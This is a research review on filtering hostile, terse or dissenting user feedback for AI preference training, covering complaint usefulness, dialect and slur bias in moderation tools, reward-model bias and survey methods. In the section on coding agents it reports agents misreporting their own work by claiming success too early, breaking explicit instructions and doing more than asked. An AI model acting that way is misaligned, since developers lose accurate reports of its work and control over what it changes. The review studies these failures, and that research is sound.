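Showing complaints to a model should not help it fix its answers if the complaints are mostly noise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that an AI model labeled relevant to anyone asking the same question (47.9% of the total). This removed personal wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

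Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then rewrote each answer twice, once given the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the complaints without the complaint and 89% with it, while Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

These gains show that models can act on complaints, but they don't show that the complaints are correct. The judge mainly assessed whether the rewrite had addressed the feedback, so a model that could read the feedback had an advantage. If a user wrongly insisted that water boils at 90°C at sea level, a model could get credit for repeating the error if the judge didn't notice it. Human annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 65 of the real cases, and agreement was weak (kappa = 0.24).

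Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with known errors. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints about each error. It repaired 95.6% of the answers with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The human check on these cases gave a kappa of 0.81.

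Some complaints about the planted errors explained the fix, while others only said something like "Wrong" or "Nope". Even these bare replies raised the repair rate, by about three percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and ten for Qwen3-8B. But when the planted error had swapped a cause with its effect, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 79.6% of answers after a bare reply and 84.8% with no feedback.

A filter for low-effort feedback might well remove one-word replies, and the experiment suggests that these can be useful when they are true. But every complaint about a planted error was true by design, and none was meant to be abusive, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often real angry users are right.

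### When a model decides which complaints are valid

A developer who distrusts angry feedback might ask a language model to sort the valid complaints from the rest. In the second half of their experiment, which is relevant to this plan, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the rewrite based on feedback had fixed the problem. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two rewrites without seeing the complaint.

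| Source of the complaint | Model that wrote the rewrites | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. But two full rewrites differ in many other ways. Models that had not seen the complaint changed tone, length and formatting more, and the judge often preferred the more polished answer even though it still contained the error.

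Models also had trouble judging errors that they could not fix on their own. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers written by Qwen3-8B, only one of them correct. It chose the correct answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than the 54.6% for planted errors, which is itself close to chance. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.24), so some of the 215 "fixed" answers may not have been fixed. The judge also did not know what the user had complained about, so it could reasonably have preferred the other answer if the user's wishes only became clear in the complaint.

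A rule that kept a correction only when the judge preferred the corrected answer would discard 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful repairs of planted errors and 66% of its successful repairs from real conversations. It would be most likely to discard complaints about errors that the judging model cannot detect, which are the complaints most useful for training it. Jin and colleagues' rule against revisions that score below the original is similar, but it may be safer because a fault is easier to spot when the revision changes little else.

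Using human reviewers instead of the model would not settle the matter either. The two sets of verdicts agreed so weakly on the real cases that the choice of reviewer would heavily affect which complaints are kept. A reviewer who finds a long technical answer hard to verify might judge the complaint by its tone instead, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why two studies disagree about the value of complaints

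Liu and colleagues describe user feedback as a noisy learning signal, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues call it highly actionable. Both teams had a model rewrite answers with and without the user's complaint, but they measured success differently.

| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints used | Whatever the detector marked as negative | Only those judged relevant to other users |
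| Measure of success | Which rewrite a reward model scored higher | Whether the rewrite fixed the problem |
| Result on real conversations | With feedback, the rewrite won 44% of WildChat comparisons if the scorer saw the complaint and 9% if it did not | With feedback, the large model fixed 89% of problems instead of 70%, and the small one 53% instead of 26% |
| Trained a model on the rewrites | Yes | No |

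The two sets of results are compatible. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a preference judge on all their real cases, it also favoured the rewrites that Gemini 3 Flash produced without feedback, by 55% to 33%. They argue that Liu and colleagues measured the scorer's bias, since it gives polished responses higher scores and fails to detect repairs.

That explains part of the gap, and which complaints were included probably explains some of the rest. A scorer that sees only the original, plain request for pasta correctly rates a vegan recipe as a worse answer. Liu and colleagues kept such cases, along with the many messages that their detector had wrongly marked as complaints.

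Their training results are harder to dismiss. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of answers that had drawn complaints, and compared them with versions trained on GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to random requests. The models trained on rewrites scored higher in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lower in all four on WildBench, where the questions are longer and more complex. In the worst case, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 on WildBench when trained on the rewrites and 56.2 when trained on the fresh answers.

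Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and a bias toward polished answers could explain some of the loss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but did not train any models, so that explanation is untested. The planted errors are good evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model find a fault it would otherwise miss, but the two teams' results do not settle whether training on complaints in bulk improves a model.

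### Frustration and pushback with AI assistants

No published study appears to compare how often hostile and polite complaints about AI answers are correct. Such a study would need both kinds of complaints about answers that can be checked independently. Existing research covers parts of the problem, mostly by linking dissatisfaction or frustration to failures.

Low ratings tend to accompany visible failures. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes 194 conversations that researchers coded for problems such as factual errors and misread requests. Users gave an average rating of 3.02 to the 45 conversations with a failure and 4.54 to the others. In *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), one of the most common frustrations engineers described was a wrong or invented answer that persisted after they tried to correct it. Two engineers also mentioned a model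 that apologised at every correction, which fits the pattern Zeng and colleagues found. Others were annoyed by long answers or constant bullet points, so frustration can reflect taste as well as errors.

Programmers very often object to the work of coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of prompts. Yet an AI judge gave 87.5% of all sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Much of this pushback seems to be a routine part of the work, and a filter that treated every objection as a sign of a bad user would remove it.

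Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what such objections are about. They used a language model to extract cases of pushback from 20,574 sessions, then had it discard any case that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and accepted 93%. A case could fall into more than one category:

| What the agent did | Share of cases |
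|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

Many of these faults would be hard to find without the user. Automated tests can catch faulty code, but they usually do not show that the agent ignored a request to leave a file alone. Among problems that the conversation showed being resolved, 91.5% required explicit pushback from the user, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. *Wink* (2026), which is based on coding runs that users marked with a "Dislike", also lists ignored instructions and unrequested changes among the most common problems.

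Tang and colleagues identified failures through developers' pushback, so their study cannot show how often pushback is mistaken. They attributed 15.4% of cases to an unclear or incomplete instruction, for which the developer was partly responsible. They also labelled the form, cause, consequences and resolution of each case, but not the developer's tone, so it is unknown whether, for example, a false claim of success provokes more swearing than a bug does. A difference like that could let a hostility filter distort the ranking of answers.

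Tone is an imperfect guide even to whether someone is complaining. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, instructs its AI judge not to rely only on tone when deciding whether a message is pushback, but to consider the message's content and the agent's preceding action too. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compares ChatGPT users' own reports of dissatisfaction with the next message they sent. The researchers could detect dissatisfaction from that message to some extent, and a change from the user's earlier behaviour or style appeared informative. A single curse from someone who is usually polite may therefore reveal more than swearing from someone who always swears.

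### Angry reports about ordinary software

Angry app reviews can be compared with what developers later fixed. *RoseMatcher* (2022) matched app reviews with the release notes for each update. In 143 of the matched pairs (20.2%), the review was a strongly negative complaint about a bad experience. *RoseMatcher* treats these complaints as indirect bug reports or feature requests, since the anger often came from a bug or a missing feature. A match does not prove that the review caused the fix. The percentage also covers only matched reviews, so it doesn't show what share of all angry reviews are accurate.

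An accurate complaint can still be useless to the engineers who have to fix the software. *Mining user reviews of COVID contact-tracing apps* (2020) found that many negative reviews of the German app were in effect reports that it did not work, but they lacked details such as the phone model and the steps that led to the fault, so engineers could not trace the fault. This is less of a problem for preference data because the developer of an assistant usually has the request and the answer recorded with the complaint. A reward model can learn from "this is garbage" if it is clear which answer the user meant.

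In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent*, Imran and Sarker (2025) identified 81 bug report discussions on GitHub with at least one toxic comment. The person who reported the bug wrote the toxic comment in about half of them. Developers resolved the bug in 45% of the discussions, so a substantial share of these angry exchanges concerned real, fixable faults.

Imran and Sarker could link 29% of toxic discussions to a proposed code change, compared with 36% and 40% in two earlier studies of GitHub reports. They conclude that toxicity makes a fix less likely, but people may also have become angry because nobody was fixing the fault. In 17 discussions, users considered a bug critical while the maintainers dismissed it or were slow to respond. Imran and Sarker did not compare the toxic discussions with civil ones from the same projects, so their figures cannot separate these explanations or show that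 rude reporters are wrong more often.

*Incivility in Open Source Projects* (2024) is a larger dataset, covering 404 GitHub discussions that maintainers had locked. Its labels record the type of incivility, what triggered it, whom or what it targeted and what happened afterwards. Researchers could use it to test whether the original complaints were correct, but they would also need to do a technical review of each one.

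A developer who relies on an automatic toxicity detector could also delete a polite report because it includes the evidence needed to find the bug. Imran and Sarker found that toxicity detectors wrongly flagged stack traces, the lists of program steps that users paste into a report to show where a crash occurred. The detectors also flagged harmless technical strings such as ".ass" and "nerd-font".

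## Whose preferences does filtering remove?

A filter can change which answer wins even if it isn't based on what each user preferred. This can happen when it keeps more of one group's feedback than another's and the groups prefer different answers.

In this invented example, 1,000 users choose between answers A and B. Group 1 makes up 60% of them and prefers A 60% of the time. Group 2 makes up 40% and prefers A 30% of the time. A filter drops 10% of group 1's feedback and 50% of group 2's.

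| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements before filtering | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Of these, for A | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Judgements kept | 540 | 200 | 740 |
| Of these, for A | 324 | 60 | 384 |
| Share for A before filtering | 60% | 30% | 48.0% |
| Share for A after filtering | 60% | 30% | 51.9% |

B wins before filtering and A wins afterwards, although the filter altered no individual judgement. Group 2 now supplies 27% of the feedback instead of 40%, and A wins whenever that share is below a third. For two groups, the shift is

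(share of group 1 × share of group 2 × gap in keep rates × gap in preference) / overall keep rate

In this example, the shift is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.74, or 3.9 percentage points. If either gap is zero, there is no shift. An ordinary reward model learns the pooled figure because it receives no information about who made each judgement.

### Misread speech and unequal service

A detector might delete half of group 2's feedback because it mistakes the group's ordinary way of speaking for hostility. It would delete praise and complaints at the same rate, as in the table, so the remaining feedback would still show group 2's true 30% preference for A. A developer who knows each user's group can restore the 48% by giving group 2's remaining feedback more weight.

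Group 2 might also complain more harshly because the assistant serves it worse. Suppose all 200 deleted judgements come from group 2 users who angrily rejected A. Group 2 is left with 120 judgements for A and 80 for B, so it appears to prefer A 60% of the time, the same as group 1. The disagreement between the groups has disappeared from the data. Weighting by group cannot restore it, and a more accurate hostility detector would not help, because the deleted messages were hostile.

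### When a detector hears anger in a dialect

Much of the research on misread speech concerns African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect "offensive" as other tweets (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). The human labels were partly at fault, since annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

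The problem has persisted beyond those models. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

A developer could use a language model to find angry messages instead. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) in effect tested this plan on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Each model then judged, yes or no, whether a message was angry and whether it was toxic.

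All 19 models found anger more often in the African American English versions, by an average of 15 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Eighteen models also found more toxicity, by an average of 9 points. The test used few messages, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically instead of collecting messages from speakers. Still, chance is unlikely to be the reason that models from nine organisations differed in the same direction.

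Suppose a filter keeps 90% of group 1's feedback and, because of a 15-point gap, 75% of group 2's. With the same group sizes and preferences as before, A's share under the formula rises from 48% to 49.3%, so B still wins. If group 2 were only a tenth of users, the overall shift would be about half a point. The loss matters more for requests that come mainly from the smaller group, since its members supply most of the judgements on them.

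Some filters assess the person rather than the message. Jin and colleagues kept only users whom a language model judged to give meaningful feedback. In a test with 15 self-introductions, Törnberg found that 16 of 19 models judged the writer less intelligent when the text was in African American English, and all 19 were less likely to judge the writer educated. A model with those tendencies could plausibly rate the same person's feedback as less meaningful, though Törnberg did not test this.

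*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to pretrain language models. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections. Pretraining text consists mostly of web pages rather than judgements of answers, but the filtering tools are similar.

The choice of tool also affects which speech a filter removes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.60), but Llama-Guard agreed with them about half as well (0.34 and 0.30). Two developers who report removing "unsafe" feedback may therefore have removed quite different messages.

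### Reclaimed slurs and mentions of disability

Members of some communities use reclaimed slurs among themselves with pride or affection. A user might address an assistant this way while correcting it, and a filter that flags the slur would delete the correction.

Classifiers often handle ordinary swearing better than reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues describe results from HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, in which four systems handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but classified most reclaimed slurs as hateful, with an accuracy of only about 18% to 40%. A good classifier may therefore keep feedback from a user who swears for emphasis but delete feedback from someone using the language of their own community, whereas a plain list of forbidden words would delete both.

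Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four newer general language models and four newer systems built for moderation on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the researchers compared the majority judgement with each system's output.

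Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). It was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every system scored below zero. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, both after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

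WildGuard, which was built to moderate conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use as a harmful request, so it barely distinguished between the two. WildGuard was at a disadvantage because the posts were not requests, but feedback on an answer is often not a request either.

Better instructions improved some systems' performance mainly by lowering their scores for everything. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language broke no rule, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A developer could use such instructions to keep some wrongly flagged feedback, but they would also let more real abuse through.

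The evidence on disability is mixed. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation*. On one dataset, Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of harmless text about the worst-affected groups, and its error rates were especially high for text about disabled people and Jews. Most of the services, however, often missed hateful text about disability. The researchers also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, but too few mentioned disability to support a conclusion.

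Other tests do little to settle this question. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how four services treated comments about different kinds of disability, which cannot show whether mentioning a disability at all makes a flag more likely. The largest gaps it found concerned sexual orientation. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), toxicity classifiers rated comments as less toxic than disabled people did, whether or not the comments were ableist. So if a wheelchair user complains that an assistant planned a route with stairs, how a filter treats the message may depend heavily on which service the developer bought.

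Achara and Chhabra found the largest disparities in OpenAI's moderation service, while Hartmann and colleagues judged it the least biased of the five they tested by swapping terms. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Swapping a term keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, whereas comparing flag rates across groups also captures real differences between the comments. OpenAI's service matters here because WildChat's maintainers use it to build their recommended "non-toxic" version. In a hand-coded sample of the service's false alarms, Hartmann and colleagues attributed 10% to reclaimed slurs, 7% to dialect and 6% to counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful remarks).

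All these tests used social media posts, online comments or constructed sentences. They show that common tools misread particular kinds of speech, but a developer would have to run the tools on real feedback to learn how much of it they delete.

### When a group has more to complain about

Assistants serve some speakers worse than others. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave models the same mathematics, algorithm, logic and planning problems in both dialects. Every model family she tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately on the African American English versions. Among nine smaller open models, accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.2 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

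The style of the answers can also be a poor match. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six open models systematically favored standard American English continuations, even when the preceding text was in African American English. The effect was strongest after negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites interview studies in which some speakers of African American English described frustration with chatbots and speech recognition, and the extra work of switching to standard English to get better results. This switching complicates any audit that infers users' groups from their wording. A user who has already switched will pass a filter that penalises the dialect, and the auditor will count that person in the wrong group.

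None of these studies measured whether users who get worse answers write angrier feedback. This is a reasonable guess, since repeated failures frustrate people, but some users may instead give up without leaving feedback, and their complaints would then be missing from the data even before filtering.

### Dialect bias in reward models

If filtering removed a group's feedback on a large scale, reward models might judge answers less well for that group. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for such a difference. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. They then translated the remaining 1,843 examples into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

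All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation, 12 of them significantly so. The drop was 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English, but in the translated version it scored the answer that supplied "1234" higher.

The same study found that all 17 models gave higher scores to standard English answers than to African American English translations of them, including when the request was in African American English. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, so they fit poorly with a reward model's usual task of scoring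 answers to requests. The translated benchmark fits that task, but its translation rules may produce unnatural sentences that a reward model would score lower for reasons other than dialect.

A preference for standard English answers may also be consistent with what speakers of African American English want. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which these speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the preference for standard English.

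Elle found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. She paired each problem with the same correct answer and changed only the dialect of the problem. A model that cared only about meaning would give both versions the same score, but eight of the ten did not on average. The direction depended on the task:

| Task | Average score in standard English minus score in African American English |
|---|---|
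| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The effects were small, and their direction varied by topic in every model. Instruction tuning could also reverse the direction. A reward model built on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average gap of +0.41, while the one built on the tuned version had an average gap of −0.19. A developer could not correct these effects by adding a fixed bonus for one dialect.

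The gaps Elle found may also matter less for training than they seem to. If a dialect lowers the score of every answer to a request by the same amount, the penalty cancels out in Bradley–Terry training, which uses only score differences. Elle scored one answer per problem, so her test cannot show whether the penalty is the same for every answer. Mire and colleagues compared pairs of answers, and the loss of accuracy they found means that the ranking of the two answers sometimes changed.

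Both studies show bias in reward models, but neither shows that filtering caused it, because both tested existing models. The preference datasets behind many of the models contain little African American English, which Mire and colleagues think may partly explain the bias. Filters could have caused this scarcity, but so could the choice of annotators and requests. The bias may also begin before preference training, since Elle found that nine base models predicted African American English text less well. Isolating the effect of a filter would require training two reward models on the same feedback, one with the filter and one without.

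### Annotators who disagree

Developers can also lose a group's preferences by removing annotators whose answers differ from everyone else's. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes such methods as assuming that each item has a single correct label and that disagreement merely obscures it. This assumption makes more sense for a factual question, such as the boiling point of water, than for a choice between a brief answer and a detailed one.

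Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at why annotators disagree in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside cases where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then examined samples by hand. A disagreement could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

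| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or invented content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Even the last row does not prove carelessness, because errors can be hard to spot and the dissenting annotator may be the only one who noticed. Yet the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. It held about 10,000 pairs, compared with about 12,000 in the version Zhang and colleagues studied.

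Keeping dissenting labels in the data does not guarantee that a reward model will reflect them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every annotator's label.

Filters that remove whole annotators for low agreement with the majority can also drop a careful annotator before a careless one. Suppose the majority calls 70 of 100 answers safe. An annotator who clicks "safe" every time without reading agrees with the majority on 70. A careful annotator with a different idea of safety might agree on only 65, and would be removed first.

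In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in real data. They used safety ratings from 123 annotators and a survey of 207 crowd workers. In both, earlier checks had labeled some people as spammers, meaning they gave low-quality or fake answers. The researchers hid those labels and tried three common filters, which score annotators by how well their answers fit with everyone else's.

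The filters often removed sincere dissenters instead of spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than about 5% of annotators. Beyond that, all three eventually moved the average rating away from the sincere annotators' average. On the crowd-worker survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's. The recognisable spammers tended to repeat one answer, but these filters work best against random clicking.

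That study concerns minority opinions, not demographic groups. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated groups directly, with 150 annotators split 80 to 20 and five labels per item. On items where the groups disagreed, standard methods recovered the majority's view and mostly lost the minority's, because a group that makes up 20% of annotators supplies three or more of five randomly assigned labels only about 6% of the time. The standard methods can also make good annotators look incompetent, because they count a consistent difference of opinion as repeated mistakes.

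But some disagreement does come from carelessness. Earlier checks of Fleisig and colleagues' data had marked 15% of the safety raters and 19% of the crowd workers as spammers. Keeping every label would preserve their answers along with the sincere ones.

Ivey and colleagues therefore built a method that estimates a separate correct label for each group and discounts annotators who disagree with their own group. On real politeness ratings, models trained on the cleaned labels predicted each group's answers better than models trained on all the raw labels. On offensiveness ratings, the difference was not significant. The method requires data on each annotator's group, and small groups need many more labels. In the simulation, a group with 30% of annotators needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, while one with 10% needed more than 15.

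Two other studies tried to separate dissent from noise. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed posts on which a minority of annotators had disagreed, and judged most of the minority labels valid and some noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label. The highlighted words overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels as between those who agreed (0.59 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Careless readers would be unlikely to pick out the same words, so many of these annotators had probably read the post and drawn the line between hateful and merely offensive in a different place. The dataset has no demographic information, so it cannot show whether the dissenters belonged to particular groups.

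### Short replies from non-native speakers

Someone writing in a second language may reply "Wrong. Do again." where a fluent speaker would write two polite sentences. A low-effort filter could remove the reply for being short, and a hostility filter could remove it for lacking the usual softening phrases. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, even bare replies such as "Nope" helped models fix their answers, so removing such replies can discard useful information.

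This risk is plausible, but none of the studies above measured how often filters remove feedback from non-native speakers. Elle tested reasoning accuracy only on standard and African American English. Some of her other tests included Indian and Singaporean English, but those texts cannot represent feedback from people writing in a second language, because a rule-based program generated them and many people speak those varieties natively.

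Tests in other languages give indirect reason for concern. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless texts with similar wording. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. A filter could therefore be unreliable for a user who switches to romanised Hindi when annoyed. Jin and colleagues' rule of keeping only English prompts would remove feedback on a request written in Hindi before a toxicity classifier was applied.

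## What do surveys show about dropping careless or hostile respondents?

Survey researchers have dealt with careless and uncooperative respondents for decades, and they can sometimes check answers against official records. Like AI developers, they encounter people who click without reading, lie for fun, or object to the question.

Surveys are an imperfect parallel to preference data because a survey usually estimates a level, such as the share of adults who voted, while a reward model ranks answers. An exclusion that badly biases a survey estimate may do a reward model little harm, as long as it affects every type of answer equally. The survey findings most relevant to preference data are about whether the excluded people hold different views from everyone else.

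Survey researchers also have tools that AI developers often lack. They can weight a sample to match the census, but a developer may know too little about its users to do this. They can also place a question that checks attention among thirty ordinary ones, but a user who sends one angry message hasn't answered any such question.

### Response rates and bias

Most people missing from a survey never answered it. In a 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies, Groves and Peytcheva found only a weak correlation, about 0.33, between the nonresponse rate and the bias, so the rate accounted for about 11% of the variation in bias. The US National Academies cite this compilation in a review of survey nonresponse, where they reject the idea that bias rises steadily with the share of missing people and that researchers could reduce it simply by working harder to reach them. As the bias identity implies,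 the error also depends on how much the missing people differ from those who answered.

### Who fails an attention check?

An attention check is a question with a known correct response. One kind is a row in a grid that tells the respondent to select "disagree strongly". A harder kind hides the instruction in a longer text, such as a question about news websites that tells the reader to ignore it and tick two particular outlets. Researchers often discard respondents who fail. According to Li (2022), in *Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior*, 80% of the papers that Berinsky, Margolis and Sances documented in 2014 discarded them.

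Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues put three attention checks in an online survey of 2,725 Californian adults, and 36% of respondents failed one of them (*Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, 2019, reprinted in Li's thesis). Younger and less educated people failed more often, as Berinsky and colleagues had found in 2014. The 2014 study also found higher failure rates among men and non-white respondents, but Alvarez and colleagues found no difference between men and women.

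More than half of the failures came from a single badly designed check, which asked people to type "government" in a box below a long list of political activities. Of those who failed it, 96% left the box empty. They differed little from those who passed, and the researchers suspect that many had overlooked the box or thought the request was senseless. A developer who used this check to remove annotators would lose many who were paying attention.

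The people who failed also knew less about politics, reported fewer political activities and took weaker positions on policy. They may have rushed, or they may be less interested in politics. If they are less interested, dropping them would make the public look better informed and more polarised than it is.

Alvarez and colleagues had one way to tell these explanations apart. They showed some people a list of four organisations and others the same list plus an anti-immigration group, and asked only how many of the organisations each person supported. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the extra group without anyone having to admit to it. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a second list, swapping who saw the extra group. These are the results for one of the two anti-immigration groups they tested:

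| Respondents | Estimated support, first list | Estimated support, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 36% | 25% |
| Failed a check | About 0% | 60% |

Many respondents who failed a check chose the lowest or highest number on the first list and repeated it on the second. Because the groups had swapped, repeating the number reversed the error. The estimates for these respondents are imprecise, but a jump from zero to 60% is hard to explain as an opinion about immigration. This supports removing low-effort answers, at least on questions that take some thought.

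### Very fast answers

Researchers can also use response time to find careless respondents without adding any questions. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2014), in *The Impact of Speeding on Data Quality*, used one American and one German election survey, each designed to take about half an hour. The fastest American respondent finished in six minutes and the fastest German in two. Removing answers that were too fast hardly changed the findings.

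In *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents* (2015), Greszki and colleagues analyzed nine online surveys and found that removing fast answers did not change the distribution of answers to individual questions, whichever method they used. In statistical models of the relationships between answers, coefficients moved by about one standard error on average, and rarely by more than two.

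Greszki and colleagues concluded that speeding through a survey mostly adds random noise, which weakens correlations. *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect for inattentive respondents in general.

Random noise has a simple effect on comparisons. Suppose a share c of annotators choose at random, while a share p of the attentive ones prefer answer A. The observed share for A is

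(1 − c) × p + c / 2

If a fifth of annotators choose at random and 60% of the rest prefer response A, A's overall share falls to 58%. More random clicking brings it closer to 50%, but never below. With enough data, the reward model still ranks A first, although it underestimates the margin.

Careless annotators do more damage if they follow a shortcut. Suppose the same fifth always choose the longer answer without reading, and A is the shorter one. A's share drops to 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, and the worse answer wins. Removing these annotators corrects the ranking.

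The same surveys also give developers a reason to remove individual judgements before removing all of an annotator's work. Greszki and colleagues found that a respondent's speed varied considerably within a survey. An annotator who rushes through a dull comparison may read the next one carefully.

### Protest answers in environmental valuation

Economists use a method called contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody sells, such as a wetland or a rare bird. They describe a project and ask people what they would pay for it. Some people object to the exercise, perhaps because they oppose a new tax or think it wrong to put a price on nature. Economists call their responses protest answers and usually delete them.

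This is probably the closest parallel to discarding angry feedback. The person is responding to the researcher's question, and the response may be sincere and well considered, but it isn't in the form the researcher needs.

Economists typically identify protesters by asking people who refuse to pay for their reasons, so whose answers count depends on how the analyst classifies those reasons. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents would not contribute to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers treated "I cannot afford to donate" as a true value of zero and "I would not donate to any fund like this" as a protest. They also assigned a true zero to people who already supported bird conservation in other ways, though such people may care about birds a great deal.

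Protest answers are common in environmental valuation surveys. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies. According to *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, the share of protest answers averaged 17.7% and ranged from zero to 59.3%.

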